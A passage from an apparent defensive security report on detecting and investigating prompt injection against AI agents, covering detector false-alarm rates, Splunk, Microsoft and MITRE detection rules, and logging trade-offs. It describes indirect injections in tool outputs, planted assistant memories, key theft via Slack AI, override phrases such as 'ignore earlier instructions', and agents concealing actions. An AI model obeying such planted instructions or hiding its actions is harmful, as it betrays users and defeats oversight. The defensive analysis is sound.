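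Ordinary text can trigger false alarms. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. Removing field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default setting, with almost no change in the share of attacks it caught. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

A detector's false-alarm rate is easier to predict than its ability to catch attacks. Liu used a rank correlation to compare the order of the detectors on the two agent benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Teams can measure false alarms on their own harmless tool outputs without creating any attacks.

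Giving a detector the user's request did not reliably help. Liu asked two general-purpose models whether a tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The models caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did. Sheltron's false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7% when it received the request, although its developers do not document this use.

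Even the best results do not establish a false-alarm rate low enough for rare attacks. In the example with 100 compromises, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% to produce as many true alerts as false ones. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alerts per million outputs.

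*PVDetector* (2026) compares its own method with six others. It uses 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, so it matters that the paper then tests on separate queries. Liu set the thresholds on the test data, which favors the detectors.

Liu used fixed attacks, but real attackers can also adapt to a detector, so the detection rates are upper limits. The tests cover only the agent's input. If a detector misses a planted instruction, it does not help find the instruction's effect, even when the agent's answer conceals an action.

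### Indicators of prompt compromise

Security teams share *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of malicious servers. Dogesec traces the term *indicators of prompt compromise* to Thomas Roccia's "The State of Adversarial Prompts", which extended the idea to AI. As quoted by Anvilogic, Roccia defines them as patterns or artifacts in prompts that suggest someone is exploiting or misusing a model. His categories include manipulated prompts, such as instructions hidden in comments, and the use of a model's normal functions for harmful purposes, such as writing malicious code.

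This definition covers prompts submitted to a model. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's prompt is harmless, so a team would have to search documents and tool results for the same patterns. Wording is also a weaker indicator than a file's checksum, because harmless texts can contain the same phrase and an attacker can easily reword it.

Teams may also lack real examples to base their patterns on. An article in the AI Incident Database describes NOVA, a tool that searches prompts for patterns, and discusses an Anthropic report on attackers' use of AI. Anthropic had not published the exact prompts, so the article proposes basing rules on what the attackers might have typed. Such rules could miss the original attackers even if they reused the same methods.

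### Public detection rules

Some public rules refer to ATLAS identifiers. Splunk's *Detection: MCP Prompt Injection*, which is off by default, searches messages between agents and MCP tools for seven fixed phrases, including orders to ignore earlier instructions. Splunk warns that security tests, training materials and discussions of prompt injection can trigger it.

The alert's text names LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), but the rule's formal label is ATT&CK technique T1059, which covers running commands and scripts. A team searching its rules by formal label would not find this one under prompt injection.

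Splunk's *Detection: AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection* searches logs of Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Splunk calls it a hunting search, meaning a starting point for manual investigation, because many harmless prompts match. It advises analysts to check whether the matched phrase came from a document or tool output, whether a request for restricted data follows it, and whether the user tried again after a refusal. Splunk labels the rule as ATT&CK technique T1055, Process Injection, which has little in common with prompt injection because it involves running code inside another program.

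Docs.rs' *atlas-detect 0.1.0* documents an open-source library that uses text patterns to detect what it describes as more than 90 AI attack techniques. One rule labels AML.T0000 "Active Scanning", but in ATLAS that identifier belongs to Search Open Technical Databases. The rule matches phrases about scanning or probing a model, which someone can write without scanning anything. An attacker can also read public research about a company without sending its assistant any text. A product can therefore have a rule for a technique without being able to detect that technique.

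Microsoft detects attempts to plant memories by searching for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Separate searches cover links in emails, links in Teams messages and links that users clicked. The search of clicked links is the most useful because it identifies users whose assistants may have saved a planted memory, and an investigator can then check what those assistants have stored.

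A harmless link that asks an assistant to cite its sources would also match. The searches cover one week by default and at most 30 days, so they can't find links that someone clicked earlier. A match also doesn't show that the assistant saved anything.

### What to log and what it costs

In its AI Telemetry Logging mitigation (AML.M0024), MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions, their data access and tool use, installation commands, and the agent's identity. MITRE suggests that logging may also deter attackers who want to remain undetected. In its mitigation on guardrails (AML.M0020), it recommends logging the guardrails' decisions, which would show, for example, that a filter had examined a document and let it through.

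The logging entry does not cover the answer as the user saw it. The displayed answer can differ from the model's output because the application formats links and images, and may add citations or remove text. In the Slack AI case, an investigator would need the model's output to find the stolen key, and the displayed answer to understand why the victim clicked the link.

The comparison rule also depends on the displayed answer. If the model's output ended with a disclosure that it had sent an email, but the application cut off that part, the user never saw it. An operator who stored only the model's output would wrongly remove the email from the list of actions to examine. An application could save the formatted text, the visible label and full address of each link, and any approval requests it displayed, which would take up less space than a screenshot of every answer.

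Logging this much creates a second copy of sensitive material. A full trace of the manager's session would include the supplier's proposal, the budget file and any emails the assistant opened. Staff without permission to open the budget file might be able to read it in the log, and an attacker who broke into the log could obtain material from many users at once. Employees may also use the assistant less if their employer can read everything they ask it.

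An operator can reduce these risks by restricting who may read the full text, recording each time someone reads it, and deleting it early. The operator could keep shorter records, such as the time, tool, recipient, file name and checksum, for longer. These are still sensitive, since an email recipient or file name can reveal a confidential deal, but they expose much less than the documents themselves.

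Deleting full text early makes delayed attacks harder to investigate. If the operator deleted it after 30 days, the short records could still show in May that the supplier's document was open when the assistant saved the preference in March, but not what the planted instruction said. The investigator could open the document and compare its checksum with the one in the log, but the original text would be gone if the supplier had since edited or deleted the file. Keeping full text for a year would preserve the evidence, but the operator would also hold a year of private conversations, nearly all harmless.
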